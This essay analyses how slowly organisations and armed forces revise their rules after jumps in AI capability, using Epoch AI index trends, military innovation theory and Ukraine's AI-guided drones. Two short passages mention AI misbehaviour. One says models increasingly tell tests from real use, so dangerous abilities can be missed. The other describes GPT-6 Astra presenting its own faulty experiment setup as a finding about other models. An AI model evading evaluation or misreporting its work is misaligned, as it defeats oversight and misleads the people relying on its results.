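# Institutional doctrine lag after sudden jumps in AI capability

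## What is doctrine lag, and how can it be measured?

Doctrine lag is the delay between a change in what a technology can do and the changes it requires in an organisation's rules and working habits. Most research on such delays concerns armed forces, and military historians have long asked why officers kept fighting in the old way after they had new weapons. AI systems gain abilities within months, while manuals, security policies and review procedures often stay the same for years, so software companies and scientific conferences now face a problem that used to affect mainly armed forces.

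An organisation's doctrine is its authoritative account of how it works or fights. It includes manuals, standing procedures and review rules, which require people to check or approve something before anyone uses it. It also includes the threat model, an account of who might cause harm, with what skill, at what cost and how fast. Many organisations never write down their threat model, but their rules still depend on one.

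Officers use an army's field manual on command posts to decide how large a headquarters to set up, how far behind the front to place it, how to hide it from the air and how often to move it. Each instruction depends on a belief about the enemy. Moving every two days makes sense if the enemy needs longer than that to find a headquarters and aim artillery at it, but not if a drone can find it in an hour. Similarly, a company's policy may give its computing staff thirty days to install the fix for a serious vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker misuse software. That deadline depends on a guess about how long attackers take to turn knowledge of a flaw into a working attack.

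What people do can differ from the written rule. The computing staff may take sixty days because nobody checks. The brigade may move its headquarters every six hours because the last one burned, whatever the manual prescribes. Some armed forces have little tradition of written doctrine, and some scholars of war doubt that a new manual changes much in how troops fight. The definition of doctrine lag therefore needs to cover both rules and practice. The lag runs from the day a capability becomes available to the day when rules that take account of it govern what the organisation does. Publishing a new manual does not end the lag if people don't follow it. A good improvisation does not end it either until a rule secures the practice, which may otherwise be lost when the people who thought of it leave.

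### Using a capability, and facing one

An organisation can fall behind a capability that it uses itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch had begun to automate part of that work day to day. Any organisation that makes such a switch has to settle who checks the charts and who answers for wrong ones. Lag in use is the period before it does, when its staff work with a capability for which it has no rules.

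Lag in defence arises when other people gain a capability that the organisation's rules assume they lack. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described an experiment with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. In an offline test, the model broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help, by working backwards from fixes that had not yet reached users. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. Such attacks had previously taken considerable time and expertise, or special access to the most capable models. The guess behind the company's thirty-day policy is now worse, even though the company has not bought or changed anything.

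A company can measure its staff's use of a new tool more easily than a new threat from outside. Staff know when they are using the tool, and managers can ask them. But strangers may become able to attack the company more cheaply without anyone there noticing.

### When is a gain a jump?

A capability jump is a gain that is well above the earlier trend, or one that crosses a practical threshold within one of the organisation's planning cycles. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a trend for testing the first condition. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

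Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without that feature had improved by 6 points a year. Extending the 14-point trend to 9 November 2026 gives a best score of about 168, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that day, and it scored 174. The previous record was 169.

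The score only just counts as a jump. It is at the upper edge of the interval and six points above the line, which puts it about five months ahead of ordinary progress. Bogaart and colleagues called the gain notable but warned that it was one data point. Epoch had also just changed its scoring method, but this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average, too little to explain the gap.

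Steady improvement can produce a sudden jump when it crosses a threshold. If a model's charts are not good enough to publish, a person has to redo them, and a modest improvement can be enough to make them publishable. That small step changes the work of the people who used to make the charts, after months of improvement that changed it little.

Steady progress also becomes a jump for an organisation that seldom reviews its policy. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen successive reasoning models held the record on Epoch AI's index, from o1-mini at 137 to Claude Fable 5 at 162. The largest of the twelve steps between them was six points, and none of the others exceeded 3.2. A security team that reread its policy at every new record would have seen a series of small changes, while one that wrote its policy in September 2024 and next opened it in June 2026 would have met the whole rise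 at once. If the index rose smoothly by 14 points a year, an organisation that revised its policy every three years would face steps of 42 points, seven times the margin by which Fable 5.2 beat the trend.

### Five stages and their dates

A single figure for the lag, such as the Pentagon's "Mean Time to Effect," does not show which parts of the process took longest. The lag is easier to study when it is divided into stages, each marked by a date that an outsider could look up.

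| Stage | What has to happen | Date that ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Someone inside learns that the capability exists and that it affects the rules | The first dated assessment that names both the capability and the rule it undermines |
| Decide | A person with the authority to do so orders a revision | The order, minute or budget line |
| Write | Drafters prepare the new rule, others comment, a superior approves it | The day the rule comes into force |
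| Build capacity | The organisation hires, trains, buys tools and changes contracts | The first exercise or test in which the people concerned can do what the rule requires |
| Change practice | People work by the rule in ordinary conditions | The first audit in which nearly all cases comply |

Suppose a cheap way to turn published fixes into attacks appears on 1 March. On 1 June, an analyst's memorandum links it to the thirty-day policy. The head of security orders a revision on 1 July, and a three-day limit takes effect on 1 September. The company then finds that it cannot test fixes that quickly. It has new staff and testing tools in place by 1 February of the following year, and on 1 April an audit finds nearly every machine up to date. The lag, from the new attack to the audit, is thirteen months. Anyone who looked only at the date on the policy would report a lag of six months and blame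 the drafters, who took only two of those months.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" that makes recognising and deciding hard. AI systems improve fast, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench a measure that does not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. The report adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability before release. In that case, the recognise stage begins before anyone can complete it.

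The date when the writing ends is usually the easiest to find, because an official rule such as the 2026 patching directive has it on the first page. The later dates are harder to find and need to be kept separate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI research, between the oversight a company needs, its capacity for oversight (expertise, staff, monitoring tools) and the oversight it achieves. A company may have the people and the tools and still skip the checks to save money or out of negligence. Similarly, a security team may be able to install every fix in three days but not do so because it has other work.

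The stages need not come in the order of the table. In war, units under fire often change their practice first, and headquarters updates the manual once someone there has collected what they learned. The lag ends when the last of the five stages is complete. There is little reason to expect the stages to shorten merely because AI development speeds up. Chan and colleagues point out that it already takes years to understand a new technology and work out a response, and that human institutions may not speed up along with the technology. They also allow that fast progress could spur reform.

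### How old are the rules?

Dates for all five stages are seldom available. A rougher measure needs only the time between revisions, *T*, and the time drafting takes, *D*, both in months. Most organisations can supply these figures.

Assume that the drafters stop taking in new evidence on the day they begin to write. On the day the rules come into force, their content is already *D* months old. It goes on ageing until the next edition replaces it *T* months later, by which time it is *D* + *T* months old. Age rises evenly between those two values, so the average lies halfway:

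average age = (*D* + (*D* + *T*)) / 2 = *D* + *T*/2

The same expression gives the average wait after a single jump. If the jump comes on a random day, the next round of drafting begins between zero and *T* months later, *T*/2 on average, and the new rules appear *D* months after that. The total wait ranges from *D* months, if drafting begins right after the jump, to almost *D* + *T* months, if the drafters stopped taking in new material the day before it.

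Two hypothetical organisations show how much doctrine lag can vary. One revises its rules every three years and takes 18 months to draft them, while the other revises its rules every six months and takes two months to draft them.

| | Slow organisation | Fast organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Time between revisions, *T* | 36 months | 6 months |
| Drafting time, *D* | 18 months | 2 months |
| Age of content on the day of issue | 18 months | 2 months |
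| Age just before the next issue | 54 months | 8 months |
| Average age | 36 months | 5 months |
| Average gap at 14 index points a year | 42 points | about 6 points |

These figures are illustrative and don't describe a real army or company. On Epoch AI's index, 42 points is more than the 36-point gap between the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 from June 2026. Six points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released four months apart.

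By this arithmetic, shortening drafting by a month lowers the average age by a month, twice as much as shortening the revision cycle by a month. Until new rules take account of it, a jump the size of Fable 5.2's adds 6 points to each organisation's average gap. That doubles the fast organisation's gap, from 6 to 12, but raises the slow organisation's only from 42 to 48, which it would hardly notice among all the other advances its rules don't yet reflect.

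The formula leaves out the time an organisation takes to recognise a jump and the time between issuing a rule and people following it. If recognition takes *R* months, building capacity takes *C* and changing practice takes *P*, the average lag after a jump is *R* + *T*/2 + *D* + *C* + *P*. Here *T*/2 represents the decide stage in an organisation that revises only on a fixed schedule. Many organisations also revise between scheduled revisions after a shock, as the company in the earlier example did, and for them *T*/2 is too long.

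The gap in index points is less certain than the gap in months, because it depends on the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI had earlier dated the change of pace to April 2024, with about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. At 15 points a year, the slow organisation's gap would be 45 points, so the choice of fit matters little here. Actual dates also give a similar gap. Between early December 2023 and early December 2026, a span that includes the slower period, Epoch AI's two trend lines differ by 41 points. The actual records differ by about 48, because of Fable 5.2.

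The pace of progress in the coming years is less certain. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI's contribution to AI research could make progress accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. In their model, this happens if each further index point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain was 9 per cent, but rising. If the pace increases, rules that are 36 months old will be more than 42 points behind, even if the organisation updates its rules as quickly as before.

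### What the measure misses

The start date of the lag is open to dispute, and the possible dates can be more than a year apart. For the attack on Firefox, the lag could start when a laboratory first had a model capable of it, when selected customers could use such a model, or when anyone could download one. The choice depends on the threat. A ministry that fears foreign intelligence services should use the earliest date, while a small firm that worries about ordinary criminals has some reason to use the last. A measurement should state the assumption in the rule and the date on which it stopped being true, with a range if that date is uncertain.

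Index points are also a poor guide to practical consequences. An organisation might be 20 points behind in a field where its old rules still work well. In Epoch's own tests in October 2026, the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements that Hong and colleagues would set for an employee's work. The researchers counted this as failure because a person would still have to find and fix the faults. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models under test too little text to finish their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented this as a finding about those models. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, and found that none met the employee standard.

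Comparing gaps in index points can understate the difference between them too. Epoch AI noted that, when the index launched, a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes about half the time. If that relation held throughout, the fast organisation's 6 points would mean tasks a little over twice as long, and the slow organisation's 42 points would mean tasks more than 300 times as long. Nobody has shown that the relation holds over such a distance, but the possibility is a reason not to treat a gap of 42 points as only seven times as serious as a gap of 6.

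A single index also hides differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A team that reviews code should use the software engineering score to judge how far its rules lag, or better, a test on its own code.

Finally, the formula counts new editions whether or not they change what anyone does. An organisation that reissues its security policy every six months scores an average age of five months even if its staff have never opened the document. Only evidence of what staff do can correct this, and collecting it takes a lot of work. Chan and colleagues expect retrospective checks of how well oversight worked to take the most effort of the oversight measures they recommend to AI companies, far more than surveys of how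 researchers spend their time or lists of what AI systems have permission to do.

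## Why do armed forces change their doctrine late?

Major changes in how armed forces fight have often taken decades. Suzanne Nielsen's *An Army Transformed* (Strategic Studies Institute, 2010) gives dates for three American cases: amphibious landings (1905 to 1940), aircraft carriers (1918 to 1943), and moving troops into battle by helicopter (1944 to 1965). A service that rewrites its manual every six years gets four chances in 25 years to include a new weapon, so slow drafting cannot account for these delays. Researchers who study military innovation look for the cause in officers' careers, outside threats, money, culture, and the distance between headquarters and the front.

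### What counts as an innovation

Scholars disagree about what counts as military innovation. The political scientist Stephen Rosen uses the term only when one of a service's main fighting branches changes how it fights, or when the service creates a new branch. Other definitions centre on a new organisation, a new weapon or a new idea of what the next war will be like. Many scholars also count only changes that made a force better at fighting, which excludes failures from the sample, although Kendrick Kuo has studied innovations that did harm.

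Nielsen's own case falls outside Rosen's definition. Between the Vietnam War and the Gulf War of 1991, the US Army overhauled its training, personnel policy, equipment and manuals, but it created no new branch and kept preparing for large conventional battles. Nielsen calls this reform, and even that took about two decades.

The answer depends partly on what counts as a change in doctrine. Researchers who study the creation of new branches find long delays and powerful senior officers, while those who study improvisation at the front, which most writers call adaptation, find quick changes devised by lower ranks. Some of the disagreements between the theories below arise because they are based on different cases.

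One way to avoid the dispute is to follow a change through three stages. In invention, somebody builds the device or has the idea. In incubation, a service tries it out in war games, exercises and small units. In implementation, the service reorganises and retrains the whole force around it. In the carrier case, incubation took most of the 25 years.

### Defeat, or a worried government

Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) argued that armed forces seldom change their doctrine much unless someone outside the military makes them. An army can go decades without fighting a war, so it has far fewer chances to learn from experience than a hospital, which treats patients every day.

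Posen gives several reasons in his MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*. An army can fall apart in its first days of fighting, so its officers care a great deal that everyone acts together. Even a poor doctrine helps with that if everyone shares it. Posen suggests that generals might prefer to keep a doctrine even if someone proved on the eve of war that it was slightly wrong. Such proof is unlikely in peacetime anyway, because exercises with a whole army corps cost too much to hold often and nobody can stage a realistic enemy. Officers also have personal reasons for caution. An infantry colonel, unlike a doctor, has only one possible employer, and he rose by mastering the present way of fighting.

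Defeat or civilian intervention can break this deadlock. Ministers intervene when a foreign threat frightens them. They lack the expertise to write doctrine, so they rely on officers who agree that change is necessary, whom Posen calls mavericks (Small Wars Journal, 2025). Posen's best-known case is British air defence. The Royal Air Force preferred bombers in the 1930s, but ministers alarmed by German rearmament pressed it to build up its fighters, and Fighter Command won the Battle of Britain in 1940.

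### Promotion, and the generation it takes

In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen (1991) read the British case differently. By the time ministers intervened in 1937, the air force had already worked out how to warn and direct its fighters, so it could absorb radar easily. Rosen argued that civilians may speed up a change that officers have begun, but rarely create a lasting one, because they do not control who rises to command. Mavericks are little help either, because they have no standing inside the service and their campaigning often hardens the resistance.

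Rosen argues that peacetime innovation begins when respected senior officers notice a broad change in the conditions of war. They form a new "theory of victory" of how the service will win under those conditions, and translate it into tasks that units can practise. Then they open a path of promotion for the young officers who take up those tasks. This last step determines how quickly the service changes, because a lieutenant needs about 25 years to become an admiral. Specialists whom a service starts promoting today will therefore reach high command about a generation from now.

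His chief evidence against Posen is President Kennedy's failed attempt to make the US Army prepare for counterinsurgency, the fight against guerrillas. The army complied on paper, but advising foreign troops did little for an officer's career, and the army's way of fighting hardly changed. Posen could reply that guerrillas abroad did not threaten the United States as German bombers threatened London, so the pressure was weaker. The two theories are hard to separate on cases like this, because a frightened government and a sympathetic group of senior officers often appear together.

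Armed forces can be slow to change doctrine even in war. Rosen found that they first have to work out what they should be measuring. British commanders in the First World War could not judge the tank properly until they judged success by how many men they lost achieving it. American submariners in the Pacific learned faster, because the navy replaced cautious captains with younger ones who sank far more ships, but the navy was slow to understand how those sinkings affected Japan's economy. In the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Military Adaptation in War*, Williamson Murray argues that most forces try to impose their prewar ideas on the war they are in, and adapt only after great losses.

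### Money, organisation and culture

Both theories concern the force that makes a change first. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) asked who copies it. To copy a change, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can adapt its recruiting, training or operations. Horowitz calls the second requirement organisational capital. A force is likely to have more of it if it spends on experiments, defines its task broadly and is too young to have accumulated many vested interests.

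A force may have the money for an innovation but be unable to reorganize around it, or the reverse. Nuclear weapons cost enormous sums but left most of an army's routines unchanged. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet several long-established armed groups never adopted it because it would have disrupted how they recruited and fought. A forecast of who will adopt a technology therefore has to consider both its price and the organizational change it requires. A state that cannot meet these demands may look for a substitute, such as an ally that can.

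An organisation's culture, meaning what its members take for granted about its proper work, may determine what officers can imagine doing. Elizabeth Kier applied this idea to the French army between the world wars. When the government cut compulsory service to one year, officers concluded that such briefly trained men could manage only a tightly controlled defence. Kier argues that this conclusion followed from what the officers already believed about conscripts and was not dictated by the cut itself.

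O'Brien's *The Doctrine of Military Change* (2016) gives a more practical explanation of the same case. France would have had to fill out its divisions with reservists, some of whom might not have trained for years. If the high command had changed its doctrine radically, units could have arrived at the front having learned different ways of fighting. On this reading, French officers were cautious because their army could not retrain, and a bolder culture would not have helped much. Culture also does not always slow change. Nielsen cites Murray's description of the German army in the same period, in which officers examined failures for lessons instead of using them to punish people.

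Dima Adamsky compared how three countries responded to precision weapons and the sensors that guide them. Soviet officers wrote the theory first, before their industry could supply much of the equipment. The Americans built the weapons and worked out the theory about a decade later. Israel used them in battle early and developed its theory last. Adamsky attributes the differences to national habits of thought, which is hard to test with three countries. But his cases show that doctrine can come before or after the weapons themselves.

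### Where new doctrine comes from

Benjamin Jensen's *Forging the Sword* (2016) is about an army that changed its doctrine fairly often. By O'Brien's count, the US Army updated its main operations manual seven times between the end of the Vietnam War and 2016, or about once every six years. Even at that pace, a new capability would wait three years on average before drafting began.

Jensen credits two arrangements for doctrinal change. Incubators are small groups outside the normal hierarchy that are free to think about future battles. Advocacy networks are the journals, schools and professional associations through which other officers learn of a new idea, criticise it and come to support it. AirLand Battle, the American doctrine of the 1980s for stopping a Soviet invasion of Europe, relied on both. Study groups in the United States and in corps stationed in Europe worked on how to strike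 the Soviet reinforcements behind the front. A corps commander had to think about events 150 kilometres beyond his forward troops, and he needed the air force to do so. Magazines such as *Infantry* and *Armor* then spread the ideas to mid-ranking officers.

O'Brien doubts that such arrangements are enough. AirLand Battle coincided with the Reagan administration's large defence budgets. In the 1950s, partly because it could not afford anything better, the US Army adopted the "pentomic" division, a reorganisation for nuclear war that left its units less capable. France had a war college that could have served as an incubator, and an advocate, Charles de Gaulle, but the college kept teaching the methods of the last war and nobody in the high command had clear authority to take up a new idea.

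In all these accounts, generals, ministers or staff colleges initiate the change. Adam Grissom pointed this out in a 2006 review of the field and called for more research on changes that begin with troops. One of his examples is the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which German gunners used successfully against tanks in the Spanish Civil War. In 1937 an official review of anti-tank weapons in Germany rejected the gun for that purpose, but it later became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the Second World War.

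Many scholars took up Grissom's call during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Griffin (2017) reviewed their findings in *Military Innovation Studies*. Nina Kollars studied gun trucks, the cargo lorries that American soldiers armoured and armed to protect their convoys. She found that informal networks of soldiers solved the immediate problem well but did not necessarily produce permanent change. Sergio Catignani, who studied the British army in Afghanistan, found that good local adaptation may even reduce the pressure on headquarters to learn, because the troops are coping.

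If that is right, units can change what they do within weeks while the full lag does not shrink. In an American case that fits this pattern, the intelligence section of the Third Infantry Division had the idea in 2021 of tethering commercial drones to fighting vehicles so that scouts could see further. *Tactical Innovation in the Military* (Greco, 2025) reports that the idea was still on its way to becoming an official army programme four years later.

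Jon Lindsay's work on military software, which Grossman summarises in *Book Review* for a roundtable on Lindsay's book, explains why headquarters and users keep coming into conflict. When the problem is stable and well understood, a standard system run from the centre works best, as in the Battle of Britain. When the problem is shifting or ambiguous, units do better with their own solutions, though other units may find these hard to copy. A force gets into trouble when its approach doesn't fit the problem, as when it uses rigid procedures against an enemy who keeps changing. The enemy has every reason to create such a mismatch, so a force may have to alternate between loosening and tightening its rules. Lindsay's example of user-made software is FalconView, a mission-planning program that National Guard pilots developed with Georgia Tech programmers. It spread because novices could use it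 quickly, and its users then came into conflict with the military bureaucracy.

### Does a new manual change how troops fight?

Some scholars, including Rosen, think written doctrine has little effect on what armed forces do in battle. This is a more basic objection to any study that uses manuals as evidence.

Nielsen's history of the US Army supports a weaker version of this. She argues that the army's new manuals of the 1970s and 1980s mattered because training, promotion rules, organisation and equipment changed along with them. Someone who read only the manuals could miss most of what happened. A single body, the Training and Doctrine Command, had enough authority to coordinate the changes.

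Posen's reasoning suggests that a manual also matters because doctrine that troops have practised holds an army together when the fighting starts and gives critics something definite to criticise. The objection therefore has less force against such doctrine.

### Three navies and the aircraft carrier

Britain, the United States and Japan all built aircraft carriers after the First World War under much the same technical limits, but used them very differently.

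Britain built the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, which entered service in 1918. But in April of that year the government had merged the navy's air service into the new Royal Air Force. For two decades the navy owned the carriers while the RAF controlled their aircraft, and naval flying offered ambitious officers poor prospects. Ministers decided in 1937 to return the aircraft to the navy, and the transfer took effect in 1939, months before the war.

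The US Navy kept its aviators, and Rear Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship captain, ran its aviation bureau from 1921. A 1926 law reserved carrier command for officers qualified in aviation. During the 1920s, officers played out carrier battles in war games before they had the ships to fight them. Rosen notes that they had only weak intelligence about the Japanese navy. They were responding to the width of the Pacific and the rapid improvement of aircraft.

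The Japanese navy also kept its own air arm, and learned from a British training mission in 1921. In April 1941 it grouped its large carriers into a single striking force, and in December it sent six of them against Pearl Harbor. Neither of the other two navies had done anything on that scale. Yet many Japanese admirals still expected battleships to decide the war, and *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, entered service nine days after Pearl Harbor. The following June, Japan lost four carriers in one day at Midway.

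Posen's theory explains the development of naval aviation poorly. Civilians intervened most forcefully in Britain, and their 1918 decision set naval aviation back. They corrected it in 1937 under the threat of war, as he would expect, but too late to help much. No defeat pushed the Americans or the Japanese to develop carriers.

Rosen's account explains the contrast between Britain and the United States well but fits Japan less well. Admiral Yamamoto, who championed naval aviation, was the kind of senior sponsor Rosen has in mind. But the officer who led the carriers to Pearl Harbor, Nagumo Chūichi, was a torpedo specialist, so a navy could evidently mass its carriers without waiting for an aviator to command them.

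Horowitz considers carriers a demanding innovation both financially and organisationally, because the ships are expensive and navies have to reorganise a great deal to use them. All three countries could pay for the ships at first, so the early differences between them must be due to organisation. Money and training mattered later, when the United States could replace its ships and pilots and Japan could not. Culture explains less of the difference, since admirals in all three navies were attached to battleships.

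A simpler explanation is geography. American and Japanese planners faced an ocean with few airfields, while Britain expected to fight mainly in waters that land-based aircraft could reach. Three cases are too few to rule this out. Still, the British experience shows that being first with a device guarantees little, and that it matters who controls the people who operate it.

### What to expect with AI

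The theories are based on ships, tanks and aircraft that governments ordered and that changed little for years after delivery. Commercial firms build most advanced AI, sell it for thousands of purposes and replace it within months. The table applies each theory to AI and lists the kind of evidence that would count against it.

| Explanation | What to expect with AI | What would count against it |
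|---|---|---|
| Outside pressure (Posen) | Forces buy AI for existing jobs but leave command and organisation alone until defeat or frightened ministers compel a change | A force reorganises around AI in peacetime without such pressure |
| Careers (Rosen) | AI remains a support tool until officers who specialise in it can reach high command | A lasting new way of fighting takes hold within a few years |
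| Adoption capacity (Horowitz) | Many states and armed groups acquire AI, and far fewer reorganise to exploit it | Rigid forces gain as much from AI as flexible ones |
| Culture (Kier, Adamsky) | Forces with the same models write different doctrines | Doctrines converge as the same models spread |
| Incubators (Jensen) | New doctrine appears first where a protected group works on it and other officers debate it | Forces without such groups revise just as quickly |
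| Adaptation from below (Kollars, Lindsay) | Units find their own uses, and practice varies until headquarters steps in | Most new uses begin with an order from headquarters |

Rosen's account fits AI least well, because a promotion path takes decades to produce an admiral and any particular model will be obsolete long before then. A service would have to build careers around a lasting task, such as directing large numbers of autonomous machines, while the software changes. Another difficulty is that AI has many uses, so no single branch owns it. Posen warns in his lecture notes that innovations crossing service boundaries are especially hard to adopt. His examples include air support for ground troops, which armies need and air forces have to supply.

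Rosen's point about wartime measures applies more easily to AI. Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems recommended targets on an unprecedented scale. A commander can count the recommendations, but that count does not show whether the strikes advanced the war's aims. A force that judged such a system by its output could learn the wrong lessons while believing it was learning quickly.

### When the weapon arrives before the rules

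Kreps (2025) argues in *AI on the Frontline* that AI has upset the old pattern of slow adoption. Laser-guided bombs in Vietnam and the US Navy's first attempts at networked battle management worked years before the services used them widely, because long tests, quarrels between services and slow doctrine kept them in trials or minor roles. But AI has gone from research to combat in months. Project Maven, an American programme to detect objects in drone video, went from training its algorithms to live operations in under a year. India deployed Akashteer, an AI air-defence network, in 2024 before it had fully settled the procedures for using it.

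She describes four routes by which AI reaches armed forces. Senior leaders sponsor some programmes, as they did with Maven. Developers try out others in exercises. Units also adopt commercial tools without permission, which she calls shadow use. Finally, developers revise some approved systems during a war, as they did with Ukraine's Delta, which combines drone, satellite and sensor data for commanders and received updates in days.

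The older theories predict much of this. Posen's notes cite the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought that armed forces would readily accept better weapons but struggle to see what those weapons meant for doctrine and organisation. Maven took over part of a job that analysts were already doing. In Nielsen's terms that is closer to reform than to innovation, and nobody needed a new theory of victory to approve it. Of Horowitz's two hurdles, the financial one is lower because commercial firms have paid for much of the development, but retraining people and reassigning authority is as hard as before. Kreps reports that NATO members apply different confidence thresholds and rules to the AI systems they deploy.

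That explanation is incomplete, because laser-guided bombs also did an existing job better, yet armed forces still adopted them late. The most likely difference is who can obtain the technology. A soldier can install a commercial AI tool on a laptop and a ministry can buy access to an existing model, whereas an air squadron could not buy guided bombs commercially. Kreps's historical parallel supports this, since soldiers in the 1990s took up commercial GPS receivers before their services had standard training or maintenance for them. In Adamsky's still older case, Israel used precision weapons in battle before anyone had a theory of them. Fielding technology before doctrine is therefore not unique to AI. Cheap commercial technology and ongoing wars make it more common.

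None of the theories explains much about a weapon whose makers keep changing it after delivery. The survey in Small Wars Journal puts the fastest cycles of adaptation in current wars at about 30 days. An army that issues its main manual every six years would go through about 70 cycles between editions. Lindsay comes closest to describing this situation when he writes about armies alternating between local fixes and central standards, but in his account the enemy drives most of the change. With AI, a supplier's update can disrupt a working procedure even when the enemy has done nothing new.

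Kreps concludes that the gap between what technology makes possible and what doctrine has absorbed has shrunk from years to months. Her cases show only that working systems now reach the field faster, and in several of them, including Akashteer, doctrine still lags. She gives a date for only one correction, which concerns messaging apps. Ukrainian soldiers began using WhatsApp and Telegram early on for convenience, although the apps leaked data that could help Russian forces track the soldiers. The government banned Telegram on state-issued devices in September 2024, about 31 months after the full-scale invasion began.

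## How has military doctrine kept up with AI in Ukraine and the United States?

Ukraine was slow to ban Telegram, but its drone units and their suppliers often change their equipment within weeks. In the United States, most of the pressure to change has come from senior leaders. In 2026, the president and the Pentagon ordered new rules and purchases in quick succession, and American forces used AI to help choose targets in Iran. Fighting and orders from leaders have shortened different stages of the lag, but neither has shortened all of them.

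### How Ukrainian drones gained AI guidance

Most of the drones over the Ukrainian front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the aircraft. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that senior Ukrainian officials did not want them at first because they thought the early models were too low-tech. They later thought the same of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. They changed their minds after Russia gained an early advantage and front-line units pressed for the new drones to avoid losing more ground.

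Like the cable, software can counter jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and if the link then fails, a small computer on the drone keeps steering towards it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, supplies AI guidance modules for $300 a drone. Steckler cites a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, whose researchers found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. To get ten drones to their targets, a unit would have to launch 50 to 100 without the software and about 13 with it. The strikes are still often imprecise.

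The clearest dates are for the Bumblebee, a drone that can complete the last part of an attack by itself. According to *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), Ukrainian forces began using it by early 2025 with funding from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. By that spring it had made more than 1,000 combat flights. Ukrainian developers work near the units that use their software and send out updates during the fighting. Brave1, a government programme, moves commercial drones, vision software and jamming equipment into combat within weeks.

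Ukraine also changed its approval rules and training. Before 2022, testing and approving an unmanned system took one to two years on average, but it can now take as little as two weeks. The country has more than 30 drone training centres and trained over 50,000 pilots in 2025. Soldiers say an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective.

The end of the lag is harder to date. Ruzic and Steckler give dates for flights, approvals and training, but not for any manual that tells every brigade when to rely on terminal guidance. In August 2025 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that AI was used almost everywhere and could make mistakes. Units may all follow one settled rule for using it, or each may have its own. If each has its own, doctrine still lags, even though the drones have flown thousands of missions.

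Ukraine can approve drones so quickly partly because they are cheap. A soldier told Steckler that his unit stops using whatever fails. That approach would work much less well for an expensive aircraft that chose its own targets. Ukraine does not field such aircraft at scale, and every unmanned system there still needs at least one human pilot.

### Do the lessons spread?

A trick that one unit discovers helps only that unit until others learn it, and the enemy may have found a counter by then. *The Quick and the Dead*, a study by Clark, Crone and Patt for the Hudson Institute, therefore examines how fast a whole force can change between engagements. It describes a repeating cycle called "Adaptation in Contact", in which fighting and intelligence work produce data, engineers use the data to revise tactics, software and equipment, and the force receives the tested changes before the enemy can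 respond.

Suppose a guidance update works for six weeks before Russia counters it, and Ukrainian engineers then have the next one ready but need approval. If approval takes two weeks, pilots have a working update for six weeks in every eight, or 75 per cent of the time. If approval takes a year, they have one for six weeks in every 58, or about 10 per cent of the time. Even an update that lasted twelve weeks would raise that 10 per cent to only about 19.

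The study's main example is Ukraine's war at sea. Small teams of operators and engineers used the data from each attack to change the hulls, payloads and steering software of their sea drones. Ukraine kept the Russian Black Sea Fleet out of open water and destroyed ships inside defended ports, though it did so with missiles as well as drones. The example is also a favourable case for updating doctrine, because a small force that works closely with its engineers has few people to teach.

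Land units are far more numerous and varied. Steckler reports that engineers need hours to fit new software to the mix of handmade, 3D-printed and factory-built drones at the front, and one analyst he cites attributes at least 80 per cent of a mission's success to the pilot's skill. Volunteer funds such as Come Back Alive can meet a particular battlefield need within days, but this may do little for neighbouring brigades. Units also cannot solve some problems on their own. Hundreds of systems operate at once along the front, where units interfere with one another's signals and sometimes hit their own side. Even if each unit chooses the frequency that suits it best, their signals will still clash unless someone assigns the frequencies.

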